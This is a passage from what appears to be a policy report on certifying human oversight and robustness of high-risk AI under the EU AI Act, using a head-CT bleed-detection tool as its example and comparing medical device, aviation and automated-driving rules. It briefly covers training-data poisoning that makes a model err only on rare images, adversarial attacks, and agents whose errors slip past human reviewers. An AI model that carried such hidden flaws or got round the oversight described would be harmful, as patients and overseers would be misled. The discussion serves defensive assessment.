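The last stage is a pilot in a few hospitals, with real patients and no seeded errors. It answers most of the objections, but it is slow. At an error rate of 2%, observing 100 natural errors takes 5,000 scans, or about five and a half months in a hospital that does 30 head CTs a day. The hospital also has to follow up patients to find out which answers were wrong. The AI Act has rules for testing Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, in real-world conditions before sale, with safeguards that include informed consent.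 A pilot of the head-CT software would instead have to follow the medical device rules on clinical investigations. A pilot can confirm the earlier trial's findings but is a poor substitute for that trial, because people should not be exposed to software whose overseers have never shown that they can catch its errors.

### When the system is an agent

The test above assumes that the software gives one answer and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. But an AI agent carries out a task in many steps, each depending on the ones before. For example, the head-CT company might add an agent that reads the scan, searches the patient's record, orders a follow-up scan and messages the surgeon.

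If each step in such a system has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a task with 40 steps has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. A radiologist who approves every step will save no time and may soon stop reading what they approve. If they check only the final result, they may find an error too late, for example twenty minutes after the surgeon received the message. H and F therefore no longer describe oversight adequately. The assessor also has to record how many steps passed between the error and the intervention, and how many of those steps nobody could undo.

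In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced silent defects, which left no visible trace. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread the evidence they had. A test that plants only obvious failures would make oversight of an agent look much better than it is. Asking overseers how confident they feel would not correct this, so the assessor needs to see which checks they ran.

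The test is also harder to repeat with an agent, which may take a different route each time, so two radiologists may never face the same error. The company could replay a recorded run up to the seeded error and let each radiologist take over from there, but what happens next will still differ. Twenty seeded errors also cover much less of what can go wrong when errors can occur at any step and in any order.

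Some systems will do badly however much their oversight is tested. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several models or agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails before anyone uses them. For example, the head-CT agent might be blocked from ordering a scan or contacting a surgeon until a doctor approves. An engineer can test this block by trying thousands of ways to get round it, without recruiting radiologists. A trial with people is still needed to test whether the doctor reads the request before approving it.

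## How can robustness be tested before sale?

Robustness is easier to test than human oversight because a laboratory can rerun software as often as it likes. But robustness covers at least four properties, and each needs its own test. Robust software copes with scans from hospitals or scanners its makers never tried, handles damaged files, resists attempts to fool it, and gives consistent answers to identical or trivially different scans. A product can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single "robustness score" is not much use to a buyer.

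### Other hospitals and scanners

The standard test is external validation, in which testers run a frozen version of the software on cases from places that supplied none of its training data. For the head-CT software, an assessor might collect every head scan from ten hospitals with different scanners over a few months and have experts settle each diagnosis. The main metrics are sensitivity (the share of bleeds the software reports) and specificity (the share of scans without a bleed that it clears).

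In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) did much of this at one Stockholm hospital. They compared three tools on 3,902 emergency head scans, 176 of which showed a bleed. All three had a CE mark and clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and two of the makers asked to stay anonymous.

| Reader | Bleeds found (of 176) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right |
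|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 108 | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| Tool B | 112 | 63.6% | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Aidoc | 159 | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| First radiologist, usually a trainee | 152 | 86.4% | 99.4% | 87.9% |

A hospital that relied on the CE mark could have bought a tool that misses more than a third of bleeds. The true figures are probably a little worse, because the researchers re-examined a scan only if a radiologist or a tool had flagged it. If they all missed a bleed, the scan counted as a correct all-clear. The makers also processed the scans themselves, which a notified body should not allow. All the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, so the comparison does not show how well the tools work with other makes.

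How far a product's performance will drop at a new hospital is hard to predict. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of FDA-approved tools for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Outside the original setting, sensitivity fell from 91% to 89%, but specificity fell from 94% to 88%, which doubles the rate of false alarms. Research prototypes can do far worse. *Acute Stroke Classification Using Asymmetric Data Standardization* (2026) tested models that distinguish strokes caused by bleeding from those caused by a blockage. The models scored highly on internal data, but on scans from other centres, more than half of their "haemorrhage" labels were wrong.

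Published evidence rarely shows whether a particular product is robust. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 studies. Of the 45 that used private test data, 38 took it from a single centre, and 36 of the 39 that used public data relied on the same dataset. FDA-approved tools had an average sensitivity of 90.7%, which was close to Aidoc's sensitivity in Stockholm but far from that of the other two tools there. Another review, *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, found four commercial products for brain haemorrhage with no published studies.

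A pass shows that the software works at hospitals like the ones tested, for the kinds of bleed that were common there. Testers should therefore report results by hospital, scanner, and size and location of bleed. The lung-clot researchers found that performance varied with the severity and position of the clot, and they also call for routine reporting by subgroup.

### Faults and missing data

To test for faults, an engineer takes good scans with known diagnoses and alters copies of them, for example by deleting slices, adding the streaks that metal implants cause, cutting off the file halfway, or putting the wrong label on a chest scan. The software can then give a correct answer, refuse with a warning, or give a wrong answer without warning. The most important metric is how often the last outcome occurs, because it is the dangerous one. Software that refused every scan would score perfectly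 on this metric, so the laboratory also has to report how often the software refuses intact scans.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test the robustness of AI agents. The researchers gave 15 general-purpose models two sets of tasks, one that required web browsing and file handling and one in airline customer service. They then made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, and divided the success rate under these faults by the normal success rate. Most models scored close to 1, meaning that the faults barely reduced their success rate. The ratio needs to be reported with the success rates themselves, because an agent that completes 40% of its tasks with or without faults also scores 1.

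Passing the test shows robustness only to the faults on the list. The assessor can add faults found in the maker's complaint records and in other products' failures, but no list can include every fault.

### Deliberate manipulation

A test of resistance to attack starts with a description of the attacker. An outsider who can send the software a few scans is a much weaker threat than an employee who can alter the training data. Skilled testers then try to cause errors within a fixed amount of time and with a fixed level of access. The usual metrics are the share of cases in which they succeed and the effort it took.

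Passing a robustness test is weaker evidence than passing the other tests. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a test can usually show only that a specific attack failed. Many proposed defences had looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack. A robustness certificate should therefore state who attacked the system, with what access, for how long and on what date.

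Testing the finished product is unlikely to reveal some attacks. If someone has tampered with the training data so that the model errs only on a rare kind of image, the model will perform normally on ordinary test scans. The assessor has to examine where the data and any bought-in model came from, which is closer to an audit than a test.

Agents are vulnerable in more ways because they act on what they read. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) stresses limiting an agent's permissions outside the model. Such a limit, for example a block on orders that no doctor has approved, is much easier to certify than the claim that no message could ever make the head-CT agent order an unnecessary scan.

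### Repeated runs and small changes

A tester could check the robustness of the head-CT software by making small changes to its input and counting how often the answer changes. For instance, the Stockholm hospital reconstructs each scan at several slice thicknesses, and the tester could run the software on suitable versions of the same scan. Running the same file twice is a weaker test because the software will normally give the same answer both times.

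Systems built on general-purpose language models can vary even when nothing changes, and a single run hides this. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 such models on questions that most people find easy, like counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If a model is right on c of the six runs, the chance that four runs picked from the six are all right is

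C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four runs from c. With five right answers out of six, the ordinary score is 83% but this one is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance of sixteen right answers out of sixteen.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. The gap was wider for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% on a single try, less than seven points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra. On the strict measure, it scored 63%, compared with 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

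Part of this fall comes from requiring a model to pass all four questions. A model with a 97.5% chance of passing each of four unrelated questions would pass all four about 90% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than that. Its answers hardly varied from run to run, and most of its failures came from particular variants that it got wrong every time. Varying the question therefore revealed failures that repeating one version would mostly have missed. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they always failed and half from questions they sometimes failed.

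These rates do not apply to everyday work, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. The results also depend on which variants are tested. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants together produced 11 failures in 324 runs. A tester who left out the hard variant would have found few failures.

The certificate also needs to include the model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasons before answering, its single-try score fell by about five points and its strict score by 17. A provider that lowered this setting after the test to save money would be selling a noticeably less reliable product under the same model name.

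Rabanser and colleagues tested agents by running each task five times and also trying five rewordings of the instructions. Models that coped well with broken tools often did worse when the request was rephrased, and reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. The newest models tested date from around mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since. An assessor should know that the study's consistency measure gives a perfect score of 1 to an agent that always fails. The measure is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, so an agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36.

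A tester can measure consistency without an agreed right answer, which is a great advantage for products like the hiring tool, although a consistent product can still be wrong. The tester can submit the same CV in four layouts, and if the applicant makes the shortlist with some layouts but not others, something is wrong with the tool.

### How many test cases are enough?

The calculation for radiologists who all stop the software safely also works for the software itself. If the software makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the test rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

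Only scans that show a bleed can be used to measure how often the software misses one. The Stockholm researchers found 176 in five months, so collecting 3,000 at that hospital would take about seven years. No tool in their comparison came close to that standard. A more modest claim is practical to test. If the software misses 5% of bleeds, a test on 200 bleeds has about a four-in-five chance of showing that it misses fewer than 10%. Finding 200 bleeds would take roughly 4,400 ordinary emergency scans.

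The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but they rarely are. Some patients have several scans. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an independent validation of another head-CT tool, used 1,419 scans from 1,260 patients and adjusted its analysis for this. Scans from one hospital also share machines, settings and a local population. Suppose 3,000 scans come from ten hospitals, 300 from each, with a correlation of just 0.01 between results from the same hospital. By the same formula as for radiologists, they provide about as much information as 750 independent scans, so finding no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 250.

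More scans from the same ten hospitals would not help much. Even if the assessor picked the hospitals at random and the software did well in all of them, it could still do badly in up to a quarter of all hospitals. If it did badly in 26% of hospitals, there would still be about a 5% chance that a random ten included none of them (0.74 to the power of 10). In practice, the hospitals that take part are seldom chosen at random and tend to be large teaching hospitals with research staff and good equipment.

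Testing on an unrepresentative mix of patients can make a product look much better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* warns of this effect. In that study, 62.7% of the patients had a bleed, compared with 4.5% in Stockholm. Tool A's alarms were right about half the time in Stockholm. With the same sensitivity and specificity, they would have been right 97% of the time in the other group.

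Errors in the answer key also limit what a test can show. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them, and Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions after a quality check. If experts mislabel more than one scan in 1,000, a test that relies on their labels can't show that software fails less often than once in 1,000 scans.

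None of this arithmetic applies to attacks. It assumes that cases arrive by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the one case that fails.

### Mathematical guarantees

Some methods offer proof against a whole class of attacks. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues made rigorous. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. If nearly all the copies are classified the same way, a small change to the original scan cannot change the most common answer.

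With two possible answers, the guaranteed distance is

R = σ × z(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and z is the same conversion to the normal curve as in the formula for d′. If σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7%, then z(p) is 2 and R is 0.5, so no change to the image smaller than 0.5 can flip the answer. The size of a change combines the changes to all pixels. A change of 0.5 could alter one pixel by half the full brightness range, or a thousand pixels by about 4 levels out of 255 each. Since p comes from a finite sample of copies, the software has to use a cautious estimate of it, and the guarantee still has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

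On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both right and guaranteed at this distance on 49% of images. At a distance of 3, the figure was 12%, and the stronger noise also cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Other methods provide a guarantee without sampling by limiting how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. These used to work only for small models, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended them to models with more than a billion parameters.

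As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, the guarantee is still much narrower than what Article 15 requires. It means that the answer will not change, but the answer may still be wrong. Software that replied "no haemorrhage" to every scan would get a perfect guarantee for all of them, and in Stockholm it would have been right 95.5% of the time. An image that someone has already tampered with can also get a guarantee.

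Classical certification applies to one input at a time, which is why *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls it "pointwise". A laboratory can report the share of test scans that qualified, but a new patient's scan is covered only if the software repeats the calculation on it. The guarantee also covers only the kind of change specified in the formula. If a patient tilts their head slightly, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, far beyond any distance in these experiments, although a radiologist would hardly notice. The guarantee also doesn't cover missing slices, a new scanner or corrupted training data.

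Cullen and colleagues fear that the words "certified" and "guaranteed" will lead users to drop other precautions. That risk is greater in a legal setting, where people could easily confuse a mathematical certificate with one from a notified body. A notified body can reasonably accept a mathematical proof of robustness as evidence about one type of attack, and should describe it exactly that way.

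### What a designated body could certify today

| Property | Test procedure | What limits a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals and scanners | Well established in medicine | Few independent sites; costly diagnoses |
| Faults and missing data | Well established in engineering | Covers only the listed faults |
| Deliberate manipulation | Established for known attacks | New attacks; hidden flaws in data or bought-in models |
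| Repeated runs and small changes | Simple, but recent for language models | Choice of variants; stability is not correctness |
| Human oversight | Used in research, with no agreed protocol | People vary, tire and know that they are in a test |

A competent body could certify the first, second and fourth of these now, if the certificate makes a limited claim. The certificate could state, for example, that version 4.2 found at least 85% of bleeds in scans from ten named hospitals, with 95% confidence, and gave a warning for each of twelve listed faults. The body could not honestly certify that the software is "robust", or that it fails less than once in 1,000 scans. For manipulation, the body could certify that a particular team failed to break the system under stated conditions.

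Robustness testing is more settled than oversight testing. It is also cheaper to repeat, because one collection of scans can be used to test every head-CT product on the market, whereas each new screen needs its own trial with radiologists. In Stockholm, one collection was used for three products. The collection has to stay secret and be added to regularly, or companies will tune their products to it. Kelly and colleagues keep about 80% of their questions private for this reason.

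Buscemi and colleagues list five robustness tests: stress testing, drift detection, deliberate fault injection, simulated attack, and a comparison of the system's confidence with its accuracy. But several of their descriptions ask only whether someone has carried out the test, which an assessor could answer by reading the provider's report. Without a pass mark in the law or a standard, two bodies could also run the same test on the same product, get the same score, and disagree about whether it may go on sale.

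## How do other product rules test the person as well as the machine?

Infusion pumps, airliners and cars that partly drive themselves can all kill someone if the person in charge misreads a display or reacts too late. Regulators in each field therefore ask for some evidence about that person before approving the product. The manufacturer usually produces most of this evidence, and none of these regulators requires people to catch a minimum share of the machine's errors.

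### Medical devices

The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out usability engineering, a process for designing a device around what its users can and cannot do. The manufacturer describes the intended users and their workplace, then lists how mistakes in using the device could hurt someone. It improves the design through small trials, called formative evaluations. In a final "summative" evaluation, representative users try the finished device in the scenarios that matter most for safety. The standard does not set a number of participants or an acceptable failure rate.

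In the United States, the FDA reviews devices itself and gives more detailed, though non-binding, advice. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) focuses the test on "critical tasks", which could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or not at all. Manufacturers are to select these tasks by the severity of the harm, because the agency considers the probability of a use error very hard to estimate. Many of these errors go unforeseen until someone watches people use the device.

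FDA slides present this analysis as a table with one row per task. For the head-CT software, one row could cover the task of checking an all-clear. The possible error is accepting a wrong all-clear, and the harm is an untreated haemorrhage. The row must also include a measure that reduces the risk, such as marking doubtful regions of the scan, and a way to test whether that measure works.

Participants must perform every critical task on the final version of the device. The conditions must be realistic enough to predict actual use, and might include dim lighting, several alarms, or interruptions. Nobody may coach the participants or ask them to think aloud, and the manufacturer's employees may take part only in rare cases. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. If emergency doctors act on the head-CT software's alerts before a radiologist sees the scan, they probably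 form a second group, which raises the recommended minimum to 30. As with the stop button, testing so few people is more useful for finding design faults than for measuring how often people fail.

The manufacturer must define success for each task beforehand, but there is no required success rate. Instead, the results should show no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better interface could prevent or reduce. The manufacturer therefore has to find the cause of each error, partly by interviewing the person who made it. Suppose one nurse in fifteen sets ten times the right dose because the decimal point is faint. The pump needs a clearer display, even though 93% of the nurses got it right. The FDA prefers a change of design to a warning or more training, because people forget training and may not have the instructions with them.

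This method would work well for parts of AI oversight, and would quickly expose a stop button that nobody can find or an "82" that half the radiologists misread. Whether it covers a radiologist who accepts a wrong answer is less clear. The 2016 definition of a use error excludes results caused solely by a failure of the device. When the software misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, both have contributed to the error, so the definition seems to apply. But if the radiologist agreed because the software is nearly always right, there may be no faulty label or button. The company could then argue that no redesign would help and that the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor would need both the catch rate and the explanation of each miss to judge that argument.

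The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, but its core expectations stayed the same, according to two consultancies, Emergo by UL (*FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices*, 2026) and Research Collective. A separate guidance from May 2026 changed what manufacturers must submit. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that a critical task no longer leads automatically to a request for test data. The manufacturer also considers how long people have used the interface safely, how complex it is, and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

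The complexity question fits AI poorly. The FDA's examples of complex interfaces include devices that users have to program or monitor, and systems with many steps or connections. Software that displays "no haemorrhage" next to a scan could look simple, but a radiologist can still trust it too much. In practice, the company may have to produce the data anyway. Lenz, who advises manufacturers, says review teams expect to see the results and companies should be ready to share them.

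In the EU, the medical device rules require manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking account of users' training and surroundings. The notified body reads the technical documentation, including the risk analysis and the report on the summative evaluation. It can object, for example, that all the participants were senior specialists, or ask for more evidence. It does not normally recruit participants or watch the test sessions. The manufacturer chooses the tasks, defines success, runs the evaluation and decides what caused each error.

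The notified body examines the documentation of every class III device, but only a sample of the devices in classes IIa and IIb. If the head-CT software were in class IIa or IIb, the notified body might not read its usability report before sale. A trial with seeded errors would fit in that report, so a medical AI company would not need a new kind of document for it.

### Flight decks

Aviation has a rule that closely resembles Article 14 of the AI Act. Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness standards, which took effect in 2013 and has an older European counterpart, requires flight-deck equipment to let trained crews perform all their tasks safely. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and crews must be able to intervene when the task calls for it. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. The rule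 does not cover sabotage or poor manual flying.

The last requirement goes further than the AI Act. Manufacturers must assume that trained professionals will make mistakes and plan for them. For the head-CT product, this might mean adding a button to retract a mistaken override before the report reaches the surgeon.

For familiar equipment, manufacturers can show compliance by describing the design or pointing out its similarity to something already approved. For new or complex functions, the authorities expect pilots to try the equipment in a mock-up, a simulator or the aircraft itself. Pilots from the manufacturer and the authority judge, without a numerical pass mark, whether the workload is tolerable and whether crews notice and correct errors. Test pilots are more skilled than many of the people who will fly the aircraft, and they often know which failure is coming.

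### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft's large engines made it handle differently from earlier 737s when the nose was high relative to the airflow, and MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the airflow. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when it wasn't too high, and the pilots would have to stop it.

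Boeing's safety assessment assumed that the crew would notice the stabiliser moving, counter it with the controls and, if it kept moving, switch off its motor, as pilots already learned to do for a runaway stabiliser. The US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds, which Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about this result.

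Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move without a command and watching how pilots coped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the test did not simulate the broken sensor that would cause the movement. A broken sensor also sets off other warnings, so crews in service would have to handle more problems at once than the pilots in the test did.

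On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a wrongly calibrated sensor. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain pulled it back up more than twenty times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again about five seconds later. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the aircraft's manual with the FAA's agreement, so neither pilot had read about it there.

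A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, and eventually switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. So pilots could do what Boeing expected, but Boeing needed evidence that they would do it reliably.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 followed part of it by switching off the motor. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

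The investigators disagreed about the second crew. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS, while the NTSB thought the report gave too little weight to the pilots' performance, including their failure to reduce thrust. Both may be right, but a certifier has to expect that some crews will forget to reduce thrust while a stall warning is shaking the controls, and it should not approve a design in which that mistake is fatal.

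The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing's own unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not known about the increase.

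A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing never presented MCAS as one complete function in its documents to the FAA. Reviewers could approve each part without seeing what the crew would have to do if the system failed. Indonesian investigators listed the assumptions about pilots first among the contributing factors, and noted that these had been consistent with industry guidelines. This is perhaps their most worrying finding, because it means Boeing could follow the accepted method and still be wrong about the pilots.

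The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. Pilots had to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again. In September 2020, airline pilots of varying experience from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe tried the new procedures in a simulator near London.

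In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to review and validate a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating a decision on a critical design feature. The law also set a two-year deadline after which new airliners would need a modern system for alerting crews. When the deadline came, Congress exempted the remaining versions of the MAX in exchange for other safety improvements.

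The rule on human assumptions would apply directly to AI. Suppose the head-CT company rates a missed bleed as a moderate risk because "the radiologist will detect it". A notified body should ask for the trial that supports this claim, and the trial has to reproduce the cause of the error. If a faulty scanner makes the software miss bleeds, it will probably also blur the images and delay the queue, so a trial that showed radiologists only clean scans with a wrong label would be easier than the conditions they will face at work.

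### Cars that ask the driver to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while the person in the driver's seat does something else. It has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that a later amendment raised the top speed to 130 km/h from January 2023. National authorities approve the cars before sale, with help from designated test organisations called technical services.

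When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a signal that the driver must take over. Unless there is a severe failure, it must keep driving for at least ten seconds to give the driver time to respond. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows down and stops by itself.

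Experiments suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, although the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers under no time pressure took between 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they are in control. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

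These results undermine the regulation less than they would undermine Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, because the car has a fallback if the driver is slow. The weak point is a driver who takes over in time but drives badly because they have not yet understood the traffic. An AI provider could use a similar fallback. If no radiologist confirms an urgent result within a few minutes, the software could send the scan to another radiologist instead of treating the lack of a response as agreement.

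The car must also check that someone is available to take over. At least two indicators, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car warns the driver, and after at most another 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. A technical service can test all of this on a track, with a test driver who pretends to be asleep. It does not have to recruit a sample of ordinary drivers and measure how well they take over, so the approval mainly covers how the car monitors and responds to the driver.

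Hospital software could monitor its users in a similar way, such as by recording whether the radiologist opened the scan and scrolled through all of it. That would catch the most careless approvals, but it would not show whether the radiologist was looking for a bleed, just as open eyes do not prove that a driver has seen the lorry ahead.

The radiologist's position is closer to that of a driver using a "driver control assistance system", which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. Under UN Regulation 171 (text on EUR-Lex), which covers these systems, the driver remains responsible. The head-CT software cannot issue a takeover request for a bleed it has not detected, so the radiologist, like the driver, has to notice the machine's mistakes without being prompted, which is harder than responding to an alarm.

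### Auditing a safety case

A UN forum adopted two sets of rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within the six months allowed by a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States to adopt through their own laws. UN News had expected both sets of rules to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), which was too early for Regulation 185.

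Both rest on a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the product is safe enough. As a law firm's summary of the draft, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), explains, the manufacturer has to argue that no unreasonable risk remains under the conditions for which it designed the car. The authority examines this argument in several steps:

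- It audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the organisation and procedures behind the car.
- It assesses whether the simulations, track tests and road tests are credible enough to support the claims.
- It reviews the safety case itself and can demand demonstrations or additional tests.
- After sale, it receives the manufacturer's reports on dangerous incidents.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that drivers can safely resume control. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, says that a system that depends on a driver must verify that the driver is ready and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. The manufacturer would need evidence that the camera recognises a drowsy driver, that ordinary drivers understand the signal to take over, and that the car stops safely without them. An auditor can look for the weakest of these three points and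 test it.

The system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", in the words of Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This standard is high but vague, with no figures to define it. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that they rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

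Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, asked the US government to clarify how anyone would measure equivalence to such a driver. It also warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles, but it would be just as real for an AI hiring tool under internal control.

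Independent testing raises a problem when its results differ from the manufacturer's. Under guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), an assessor who finds an apparent fault gives the results to the manufacturer, which repeats the test. If the manufacturer gets the same result, it must develop a remedy. If not, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. This procedure is sensible for a braking test, but two properly run trials with twenty radiologists could easily differ by ten percentage points through chance alone. An AI company and its notified body would therefore have to agree beforehand how to combine the results.

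Regulators are still working out how to test the people. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that test users should resemble the people expected to use the system and should not all be engineers. The Commission also proposed encouraging manufacturers to justify the number of participants statistically. But on the same day, it removed references to user numbers and sample-size statistics from the proposed guidance on testing the fallback response (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

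Vehicle regulators have not settled the definition of an attentive driver. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lists the zones where a driver might need to look, including the mirrors, windows and instruments. In the autumn, four countries and a road safety organisation proposed adding that drivers must be physically able to reach the controls and must have responded appropriately to the handover. GlobalAutoRegs' collection also includes a British note on requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment. The AI Act has the same problem with the word "effectively", but the vehicle regulators have a working group trying to fix theirs.

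For the head-CT software, a safety case would have a clear advantage over a checklist because the company would have to state that patients do better with the radiologist than with the software alone, and connect that claim to its trial, training material and screen. A notified body could reject the case if the link to the trial was missing. The notified body would still need its own pass mark, because a well-written argument can make a 60% catch rate sound adequate.

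### The regimes side by side

Aviation and road traffic rules also require operators to be licensed, a safeguard the AI Act lacks. Pilots need a licence, training for the type of aircraft they fly, and regular simulator checks. Drivers need a licence too, though the FIA points out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a car's technical ability to drive does not ensure that an everyday driver will know how to operate the system safely. Radiologists are licensed to read scans but not to oversee software, and recruiters need no licence at all. The AI Act leaves the overseer's competence to the deployer, so the test before sale matters more than it does for an airliner.

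| Regime | Object tested | Tester | Test subjects | Pass mark | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, EU (IEC 62366-1) | Safe use of the finished device | Manufacturer; a notified body reviews the file | Representative users, no fixed number | Criteria set by the manufacturer | Incident reports; audits by the notified body |
| Medical devices, US (FDA guidance) | Critical tasks in simulated use | Manufacturer; the FDA reviews the results it receives | At least 15 from each user group | No serious use errors that better design could prevent or reduce | Incident reports; FDA inspections |
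| Airliners (25.1302) | Crew tasks, intervention and error management | Manufacturer and aviation authority, with some decisions delegated | Mostly test pilots, sometimes airline pilots | Expert judgement, no error rate | Crew training and checks; mandatory fixes |
| Automated lane keeping (UN Regulation 157) | Takeover request, driver monitoring and automatic stop | Approval authority or technical service | The car, with a test driver | Fixed times, including at least ten seconds to take over | Data recorder in the car; checks on production |
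| Fully automated driving (UN Regulation 185, not yet in force) | Safety case and safety management system | Manufacturer; the authority audits and may test | Users and other road users where relevant, with guidance still in draft | No unreasonable risk; at least a competent and careful driver | Continuous monitoring and incident reports |
| AI Act | Design that enables effective oversight | Provider; a notified body for some systems | None required | "Effectively", with no figure | Provider's monitoring; audits where a notified body is involved |

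## Does a certificate still hold after the product or its use changes?

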